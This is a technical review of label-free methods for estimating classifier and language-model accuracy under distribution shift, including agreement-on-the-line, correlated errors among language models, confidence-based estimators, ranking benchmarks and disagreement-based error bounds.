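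At a new hospital, half of all scans show a shadow. This could be label shift, where half the patients have pneumonia and the disease looks the same as before. The classifier is then still right about 90% of the sick and 90% of the healthy, so its accuracy remains 90%. It could also be covariate shift, where more patients have shadows from every cause but the chance that a given scan indicates pneumonia is unchanged. The classifier is then right about 180/260 of patients with a shadow (69%) and 720/740 of those without one (97%), so its accuracy is 83%.

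The scans are the same in both cases, and so is the agreement between any classifiers run on them. Any method that uses only these data must therefore give the same estimate whether the true accuracy is 90% or 83%. A user who knows which kind of shift has occurred can calculate the right accuracy by reweighting the familiar data, but that knowledge has to come from outside the scans.

ALine makes an assumption about a particular set of models instead of about the shift. It assumes that the models' accuracies follow a line and that the agreements between pairs of them follow the same line. Garg and colleagues' result concerns arbitrary classifiers, but a user with 30 trained networks needs only their 30 accuracies, which the assumption can yield correctly without identifying the correct label of every input. The evidence for the assumption is that the lines have matched on many benchmarks.

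Without labels, a user can check only part of this assumption. The evidence for the rest comes mostly from datasets whose makers tried to define classes the same way in the familiar and shifted data, so that a dog in fog, for example, is still labeled a dog. These datasets contain little deliberate concept shift, so they can't show how often ALine would fail where class definitions differ.

### Accuracy lines that turn downwards

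Choosing the model with the best ID accuracy also assumes that the accuracy line slopes upwards. Teney and colleagues found downward trends within Camelyon17. They froze all but the last layer of each of their ten networks and retrained that layer from scratch with ten random seeds. Saving the result after each of ten epochs gave them 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every original network, longer retraining slightly raised ID accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

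These runs covered a narrow range of ID accuracy, so Teney and colleagues also trained 24 copies of the last layer at once. To make the copies differ, they penalized any two that responded to the same features. The resulting classifiers covered a much wider range. In some plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, peaked and then fell.

The choice of models can hide such a pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers from the tenth epoch and plotted all ten original networks together, the downward trends disappeared and a vertical streak remained. They argue that earlier studies overlooked reversals because those studies compared finished models of different architectures. They found some degree of reversal in four of five further datasets, including bird photos with misleading backgrounds and a task of classifying research papers from different years.

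The cause, in their account, is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the familiar data but misleads in the shifted data. Suppose, in a regression example, that the reliable features predict a quantity with a mean squared error of 0.50 on both datasets. A spurious feature equals the quantity plus noise, with a noise variance of 0.25 on the familiar data and 4 on the shifted data. A model fitted to the familiar data gives this feature a weight of two thirds, which cuts the ID error from 0.50 to 0.17 but raises the OOD error from 0.50 to 1.83. Models that rely more on the feature, up to that weight, therefore do better on ID data and worse on OOD data.

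Sanyal and colleagues produced full reversals by adding the further condition that networks perfectly fit wrong labels in the training data. In one experiment, networks had to sort handwritten digits into those below five and the rest, and each digit's colour was partly correlated with its label. The researchers flipped some of the labels, trained networks until they made no errors on the training set, and tested them on clean data in which colour was less informative. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were flipped, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

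They repeated this with more than 400 networks on a version of fMoW in which the region of a satellite image was correlated with its label, and here they applied label noise with a probability of 0.5.

| Training labels | Fit to the training set | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because training stopped early | Positive but weaker |

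Neither a spurious correlation nor noisy labels reversed the relation alone. The label noise in this experiment was extreme, so the result isn't evidence that reversals are common on carefully labelled benchmarks. The result matters more for automatically collected data, where large networks may memorise many wrong labels.

Sanyal and colleagues also proved a bound that explains how memorising wrong labels can do this harm. They assume a linear classifier and a shift that changes only nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the correct label. To fit wrong labels, the classifier has to put some weight on such features. Suppose it uses n of them, with weights between τ and M in size, and that the shift pushes its score towards the wrong class by γ per unit of weight on average. If C is the largest score of any input that the classifier assigns to the positive class, and C is at most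 nτγ, then the shift pushes each such input across the decision boundary with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−Γ), where Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Here σ measures how much the shift varies from input to input. If the weights are equal, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C is half its limit, then Γ = n/32. With 32 nuisance features, at least 63% of these inputs change sides, and with 100, at least 96% do. A larger training set with the same share of wrong labels has more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier uses more nuisance features. In their simulations, adding noisy data therefore raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy.

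Neither paper's main experiments include the agreement of pairs, so we can only infer how ALine would behave on these reversed lines. A hypothetical two-class set of bird photos suggests that it depends on the mix of models. One kind of model classifies by the background, which matches the bird in 95% of familiar photos and 50% of shifted ones. The other kind classifies by the bird itself, is right 85% of the time on both sets and makes its mistakes independently.

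| Pair | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy | ID agreement | OOD agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two background models | 95% | 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Two bird models | 85% | 85% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| One of each | 90% | 67.5% | 81.5% | 50% |

The accuracies fall from left to right, while the pairs of models of the same kind lie on a rising diagonal. A collection of only background models would show no drop in agreement, and ALine would estimate their OOD accuracy at about 95% instead of 50%. In a mixed collection, pairs of a background model and a model that ignores the background lie far below the others, and this scatter would give the user reason to distrust the estimate. This suggests including models trained in different ways, although ordinary training may not produce any that ignore the background.

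Networks that memorise the same wrong labels could fail like the background models. If they put similar weights on the same nuisance features, a shift would push them towards the same mistakes and their agreement would stay high. In their tests of test-time training, Kim, Sun and colleagues did measure agreement when the accuracy relation turned negative, and the agreement line didn't match the accuracy relation.

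### Shared mistakes among language models

Two models agree on an input if both are right or if both give the same wrong answer:

agreement = P(both right) + s × P(both wrong)

Here s is the share of the inputs both models get wrong on which they give the same wrong answer. It is always 1 with two classes but can vary with more, and a higher s raises agreement without making either model more accurate.

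*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured s on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so they are well behind those in use today.

| | HuggingFace leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
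| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

Even unrelated models would tend to share wrong answers more often than if they guessed at random, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But some pairs agreed far more often than that. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

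Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. For two models from different companies, their fitted formula for Helm gives an s of about 60% if both have average accuracy and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. A user therefore can't remove shared mistakes just by choosing good models from different developers.

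Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so they subtract the agreement that one would expect by chance. Their measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models would agree if they made their mistakes independently and chose at random among the wrong options. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than this, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their final answers.

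For example, suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. By chance, they would both be right on 64% and give the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they are actually both right on 72% and both wrong on 12%, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, they agree on 79.2% and κ is 0.40.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two collections of difficult questions, κ rose strongly with accuracy, and more so for models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions explained little of the rise. A preliminary analysis suggested that using a different architecture may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse.

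Similarity between models can distort an estimate of accuracy. In a separate experiment, Goel and colleagues asked language models to judge whether other models' free-form answers were correct, without access to the right answers. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Across nine judges, greater similarity to the judge still predicted a higher mark after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

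Kim, Garg and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model as a judge and scored other models by how often their answers matched the judge's. Each judge's scores were too high for models less accurate than the judge, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and too low for more accurate models, which lost points when they were right and the judge was wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found more recently that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. This is one specialised test, and the 87% isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard figures, but the results show that shared mistakes remain a problem with newer models.

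None of these studies compares agreement on familiar data with agreement on shifted data, so they don't show directly whether the two lines match. A high s becomes a problem when accuracy falls and the models continue to share their mistakes. In the example above, it brings agreement to 79.2%, very close to the models' accuracy of 80%. Suppose both models drop to 60% accuracy on shifted data, with both right on 48% of questions and both wrong on 28%. If they still give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, their agreement is 64.8%, a fall of 14 points, while their accuracy has fallen by 20. If s rises to 90%, agreement is 73.2%, a fall of only 6 points.

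For pairs of current language models, the agreement line will therefore probably be too high and the estimates too optimistic. This is an inference from older models and from tests without a shift. It also concerns comparisons between models of different quality, so a collection of similar models could behave differently.

The R² check can't detect shared mistakes if all pairs share them to a similar degree. A line close to the diagonal could mean either that the shift is mild or that the models make the same mistakes. A user with several model families can fit one line to pairs from the same family and another to pairs from different families. If the first line is clearly higher, shared mistakes are affecting the estimate. If the lines coincide, shared mistakes may still be affecting it, because accurate models from different developers also tend to give the same wrong answers.

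## How the estimator compares with other label-free methods

Even where ALine's error is large, the other label-free methods may do worse. Most of them use a model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to the label it predicts. They therefore need only the model under test, while ALine needs a collection of models.

### What each method computes

The table follows the formulas from Baek and colleagues (2022), except for difference of confidences, where they swap the signs of the confidence terms. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct version. C_ID and C_OOD are a model's average confidence on ID and OOD inputs.

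| Method | Estimate of OOD accuracy | Models needed | ID labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | C_OOD | One | No |
| Difference of confidences (DoC) | Acc_ID − (C_ID − C_OOD) | One | Yes |
| Average thresholded confidence (ATC) | Share of OOD inputs with a confidence score above t | One | Yes, to set t |
| Raw agreement | Agr_OOD(h, h′), for the average of the pair | Two | No |
| Projection norm | None, only a distance that tracks accuracy | One, plus a second trained on its predictions | No |
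| ALine | The fitted agreement line, applied to ID accuracy | Three or more | Yes |

Suppose a chest X-ray classifier is right on 90% of familiar scans, with an average confidence of 95% on those scans and 88% on scans from a new hospital. The average-confidence method estimates 88% accuracy at the new hospital. DoC subtracts the 7-point drop in confidence from the 90% and estimates 83%. For ATC, the user gives each scan a score and finds the threshold that 90% of the familiar scans exceed. If 79% of the new scans exceed it, the estimate is 79%. The score can be the confidence or the negative entropy Σ_k p_k log p_k, which is highest when one class has all the probability. Baek and colleagues used negative entropy.

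Each of these estimates depends on an assumption about the new scans. Average confidence is right if the classifier's average confidence on those scans equals its accuracy. DoC still works if the classifier is overconfident, provided it is equally overconfident on both sources. ATC requires the share of low-scoring scans to keep matching the share of errors. A user can't check these assumptions without labels, so Kirsch and Gal's objection to calibration assumptions applies to confidence methods too.

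To compute the projection norm, the user trains a second network on the first network's predictions for the shifted data and measures the distance between the two networks. This distance can show on which data a model does better or worse, but it doesn't estimate the model's accuracy.

### Estimating the value of the accuracy

Baek and colleagues compared ALine with four of these methods on ten shifts. The table gives the MAE in percentage points.

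| Shifted test set | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | Average confidence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 3.87 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 7.64 | 8.23 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 11.50 | 66.2 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10C fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 3.93 | 4.47 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10C snow | 1.32 | 1.31 | 5.49 | 5.94 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10C saturation | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.51 | 2.03 | 4.14 |
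| fMoW | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.60 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 | 0.27 | 2.97 | 0.75 | 2.46 | 8.69 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.57 | 13.30 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 12.12 | 5.02 | 4.46 | 7.35 |

ALine-D has the lowest error on seven of the ten shifts. ATC does better on ImageNetV2 (1.14 against 2.06 points) and slightly better on snow (by 0.01 points). Average confidence does better on iWildCam (4.46 against 4.95 points).

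On the eight shifts with a strong line, ALine-D is off by 1.5 points on average and ATC by 1.9. Most of this difference comes from RxRx1. On the other seven shifts the averages are 1.65 and 1.72, so ATC, which uses one model at a time, does nearly as well as ALine-D, which uses the whole collection. ALine-D's advantage is clearer for weak models, whose accuracy ATC estimates poorly, and on Camelyon17, where ATC's error is more than twice as large.

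The 66.2-point error for average confidence on ImageNetV2 is hard to believe. The accuracy line puts a model with 80% ID accuracy at about 69% on ImageNetV2, so even if that model were 100% confident about every photo, its estimate would be off by only 31 points. The 66.2 figure is probably a mistake or the result of unusual model outputs.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) repeats the comparison with fine-tuned models. The image models are linear probes on CLIP features, and the language models come from the GPT, OPT and Llama families. This table gives mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), so its values are not comparable with those from 2022. The entries for the three corruption benchmarks exclude corruptions with a weak agreement line.

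| Shifted test set | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | DoC | Average confidence | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10C | 4.73 | 5.44 | 6.90 | 11.91 | 11.49 | 17.39 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.99 | 1.95 | 2.60 | 5.36 | 4.93 | 16.95 |
| CIFAR-100C | 6.79 | 7.17 | 8.18 | 14.96 | 17.58 | 17.66 |
| ImageNet-C | 14.17 | 15.03 | 15.90 | 13.42 | 22.83 | 32.27 |
| ImageNetV2 | 8.43 | 8.44 | 3.02 | 8.43 | 15.53 | 22.21 |
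| fMoW | 7.29 | 14.26 | 12.17 | 8.76 | 19.87 | 141.31 |
| OfficeHome, art | 13.94 | 17.78 | 38.52 | 44.40 | 19.68 | 40.60 |
| OfficeHome, clip art | 11.70 | 14.04 | 33.81 | 28.77 | 14.97 | 33.44 |
| OfficeHome, product | 11.78 | 14.64 | 84.18 | 75.44 | 63.05 | 39.88 |
| OfficeHome, real | 10.18 | 12.65 | 27.72 | 28.85 | 21.85 | 36.20 |
| SQuAD-Shifts, Reddit | 3.48 | 3.61 | 19.06 | 9.18 | 30.94 | 26.56 |
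| SQuAD-Shifts, Amazon | 4.93 | 3.61 | 24.35 | 7.31 | 34.93 | 26.46 |
| SQuAD-Shifts, *New York Times* | 1.75 | 1.64 | 4.01 | 2.80 | 25.96 | 23.46 |
| SQuAD-Shifts, new Wikipedia | 6.58 | 6.33 | 5.18 | 7.50 | 25.96 | 25.24 |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 0.41 | 0.55 | 12.00 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| SNLI | 2.10 | 2.90 | 6.30 | 8.40 | 3.80 | 2.50 |

One of the two ALine versions has the lowest error on 13 of the 16 entries. ATC again does better on ImageNetV2, this time by a wide margin, and slightly better on the new Wikipedia questions. DoC is slightly better on ImageNet-C. Since ATC beat ALine on ImageNetV2 with two very different collections of models, its advantage on that shift is probably not due to chance.

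ALine's gains on SQuAD-Shifts are large, especially against ATC. On the Amazon questions, ALine-D is off by 3.61% and ATC by 24.35%, but DoC, the best confidence method, is off by only 7.31%. The methods also estimate different scores. Confidence has no obvious counterpart to F1, so Saxena and colleagues had the confidence methods estimate the share of answers that exactly match the correct one, while ALine estimated F1.

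For the confidence methods, both papers report the lower of two errors, with and without temperature scaling. This gives those methods a small advantage, because a user without OOD labels would have to guess which version is better. The 2024 table leaves out shifts with a weak agreement line, which favours ALine.

### Ranking models

A hospital that only wants to choose the best of several classifiers needs a method that ranks them correctly, even if the estimated accuracies are all wrong. *ODP-Bench* tested how well ten methods rank models, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, it computed the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and it counted the method as effective on that dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

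Deng and colleagues ran a similar test of 12 scores on 13 shifted datasets. All 12 need only one model, so ALine was not included. They argue that confidence alone is not enough, because a model can be very confident while predicting only a few of the classes. They recommend the nuclear norm, which measures confidence and the spread of predictions together. If P is a table of the model's predicted probabilities, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of k classes, the score is

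(sum of the singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

With ten classes and many inputs, the score is 1 if the model is certain of every prediction and predicts all classes equally often. It drops to 0.32 if the model is certain but always predicts the same class, and to 0.1 if it gives every class the same probability on every input.

Confidence optimal transport (COT) also accounts for both properties. It measures how far the model's predicted probabilities on the shifted data are from a reference mix of labels, such as the mix in the ID data. COTT adds a threshold. The table gives averages over datasets. Those for *ODP-Bench* are calculated from its published results.

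| Method | *ODP-Bench*: average rank correlation | *ODP-Bench*: effective on (of 29) | Deng and colleagues: average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.67 | 20 | Not tested |
| ATC | 0.68 | 19 | 0.76 |
| COTT | 0.59 | 18 | Not tested |
| COT | 0.36 | 7 | 0.85 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.46 | 7 | 0.88 |

Agreement and ATC are practically tied for the lead in the first benchmark. It isn't certain that the Agreement scores come from ALine. The benchmark's list of methods describes them as based on the agreement line, but its discussion attributes their success to the equality of disagreement and error, which concerns raw agreement.

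The two benchmarks give conflicting results for the nuclear norm. On ImageNetV2, its rank correlation is 0.260 in *ODP-Bench* and 0.939 in the test by Deng and colleagues, some of whom developed the score. ATC's is 0.99 in both. *ODP-Bench* used 109 ready-made ImageNet networks from one library, while Deng and colleagues used 180 from another, along with 90 vision-language models without fine-tuning. ATC sets its threshold separately for each model on labelled ID data, which should make it less sensitive to differences in models' overall confidence. The nuclear norm has no such correction, so its ranking may depend more on which models the user compares.

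Neither benchmark includes the simplest baseline, ranking the models by ID accuracy. On a shift with a rising accuracy line, this gives the same order as ALine-S, so the high correlations on datasets such as ImageNetV2 don't show that a method provides any information beyond ID accuracy.

The leading methods fail on CheXpert, the chest X-ray dataset in *ODP-Bench*. The rank correlation is −0.53 for Agreement, 0.05 for ATC and −0.85 for COTT. The test set consists only of women who are ill, the group on which models do worst. If two classifiers independently label 40% of these patients ill, their accuracy is 40% and they agree on 52% of the scans. If they label only 10% ill, their accuracy falls to 10% but their agreement rises to 82%. This may be why Agreement's correlation is negative. A test set with a single correct label is not enough to cause the failure, though. When *ODP-Bench* ranked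 models on one PACS class at a time, with seven classes to choose from, the correlations for Agreement were between 0.68 and 0.92. *ODP-Bench* therefore attributes the failure to spurious correlations, such as one between a patient's sex and the diagnosis in the training data.

The results also depend on how the models were pretrained. On PACS, ATC and COTT ranked models best when the models started from CLIP weights, while Agreement did best with ordinary supervised pretraining. This is a disadvantage for Agreement because many developers now start from models like CLIP.

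### Ranking test sets

A user with a single model may want to know at which of several hospitals it will do worst. Baek and colleagues tested this kind of comparison by having ALine-D rank the CIFAR-10C corruptions for one ResNet18. Its rank correlation was 0.995, slightly above the projection norm's 0.98, and the R² values were nearly identical (0.974 and 0.973). Both methods are too close to perfect on this benchmark for it to show which is better.

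Deng and colleagues compared their 12 scores on a wider range of data: corrupted photos, bird pictures and photos altered with simulated depth effects. For each model, they measured how closely a score tracked accuracy across test sets. The nuclear norm had the highest average R², at 0.984, followed by COT at 0.971. ATC averaged 0.891 but did best on the photos with depth effects. This comparison also left out ALine.

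A user can convert these scores to accuracies with a line fitted to corrupted copies of labelled ID photos, since a corrupted photo keeps its label. Deng and colleagues found that real shifted datasets, including ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, lay close to such a line for the nuclear norm. This conversion requires only one model. However, the nuclear norm became unreliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. At many hospitals, pneumonia falls well below that ratio. Class imbalance did not affect average confidence or DoC.

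### An upper bound on the error

All the estimates so far can be too high or too low. For a decision about patients, a limit that the error almost never exceeds may be more useful. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) derives such a limit from the disagreement between the model and a second classifier trained to disagree with it.

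The disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers is their disagreement on OOD data minus their disagreement on ID data:

Δ(h, h′) = Dis_OOD(h, h′) − Dis_ID(h, h′)

If the correct labels y* take the place of h′, disagreement becomes error, and so

OOD error of h = ID error of h + Δ(h, y*)

This holds by definition, but the last term requires OOD labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a critic, a classifier trained to agree with h on ID data and to disagree with it as often as possible on OOD data. They assume that the correct labels have no larger discrepancy than the critic:

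Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, critic)

The argument for this is that the critic's training works against h, while the correct labels do not depend on h at all. With n_S ID and n_T OOD examples, the following bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

OOD error ≤ measured ID error + measured Δ(h, critic) + √((n_S + 4n_T) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_S × n_T))

The critic is a linear classifier that works on the features of h or on its raw class scores. On ID data its training uses the ordinary logistic loss, with the predictions of h as the labels. On OOD data, training penalises agreement with the label y that h predicts:

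log₂(1 + exp(critic's score for y − its average score for the other classes))

Rosenfeld and Garg train critics from several starting points and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.

Suppose h has an ID error of 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of ID and 21% of OOD inputs. The first two terms of the bound add up to 23%. With 2,000 examples from each source and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 7.6 points, so the OOD error is at most 30.6% and the accuracy at least 69.4%. Small samples make the bound much weaker. With only 68 OOD examples, as on some of the shifts tested, the last term is at least 18 points.

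The table compares the bound with confidence methods on 11 image benchmarks. Coverage is the share of cases in which a method did not overestimate accuracy. The last column includes only the cases in which the method overestimated it.

| Method | MAE (points) | Coverage | Average overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 11.8 |
| DoC | 10.5 | 17% | 12.2 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 |
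| COT | 6.9 | 26% | 8.5 |
| Bound, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | None |
| Bound, critic on class scores | 15.0 | 99% | 0.1 |
| The same without the last term | 8.3 | 76% | 7.2 |

ATC has the smallest average error but overestimates accuracy in 70% of cases. The bound almost never overestimates it, but its estimates are typically 15 points too low. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried subtracting a safety margin from confidence estimates. When they chose the margin on all datasets but one, the adjusted estimates missed the intended coverage on the remaining dataset and had a higher MAE than the bound. The comparison doesn't include ALine, but its estimates tended to be too high in 2022, so its coverage could be low as well.

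The bound is only "almost" provable because it depends on the assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound. It is therefore no easier to verify without labels than ALine's assumption, but it is easier to reason about. For example, they could predict that it would fail more often for networks trained to make ID and OOD features indistinguishable, because a critic then has little difference between the features to use. Coverage for such networks was 75%.

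Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, made the bound tighter. Some shifted inputs look just like familiar ones, and on these the original method trains the critic both to agree and to disagree with h, which can make the critic more pessimistic than necessary. Mishra and Liu train a classifier to tell ID from OOD inputs, then multiply the penalty for agreement on each OOD input by the classifier's probability s(x) that the input is OOD. Inputs that could have come from either source therefore hardly count. This also requires assuming that, where the sources overlap, h makes no more errors on OOD data than on ID data.

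The change reduced the MAE from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but coverage fell from 99% to 93%. With δ = 0.01, the bound should fail in about 1% of cases, but it failed in almost 7%. Mishra and Liu suspect that the method sometimes overestimates the overlap. The overestimates were small, averaging 2.9 points. Their theory also has a term for correct labels that differ between the two sources, but computing it requires OOD labels, so they set it to zero. A change in what counts as pneumonia could therefore invalidate this bound as well as the original.

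### Language models

Recent language models often answer in free text, so there is no fixed list of classes whose probabilities a user could average. Methods for these models instead check whether a model's answers are consistent. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) compares a model's direct answer to a complex question with the answer it reaches in steps. For example, a model might answer "Eleanor Roosevelt" when asked who was First Lady when the Second World War ended. But it might answer "Harry Truman" when asked who was president then, and "Bess Truman" when asked who Truman's wife was. The two final answers conflict, so at least one is wrong.

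They tested 12 models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on four sets of such questions. The more consistent a model was, the more accurate it tended to be, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.94 depending on the dataset. To turn consistency into an estimate, they left out one model at a time, fitted

accuracy ≈ a × consistency + b

to the other 11, and applied the line to the model left out. The average error was 3.0 points, ranging from 2.1 to 4.7 across datasets. The same procedure with self-consistency, which measures how well ten sampled answers to one question agree, was off by 4.6 points, although it needs ten answers per question instead of three. Given correlations this high, guessing the average accuracy of the other 11 models would probably be off by about twice as much as the consistency estimate.

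The estimator that Bottman and colleagues call label-free needs no labels for the model left out, but fitting a and b requires the accuracy of the other 11 models on the same questions. Anyone who has the correct answers to those questions could score the twelfth model directly. The estimator would save labelling if the other models' results were published but the answers were not. On a new dataset, a user would have to use a line fitted to another dataset, and Bottman and colleagues don't report how well that works. ALine, by contrast, gets its slope and intercept from unlabelled data.

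The method also needs someone to break each question into steps, which human annotators had done for these four datasets. For five newer models that reason at length before answering, the researchers extracted the steps from the models' own reasoning. With these models, they tested only whether consistency helps identify which individual answers to trust. It improved on self-consistency in all 16 comparisons, and 12 of the improvements were statistically significant.
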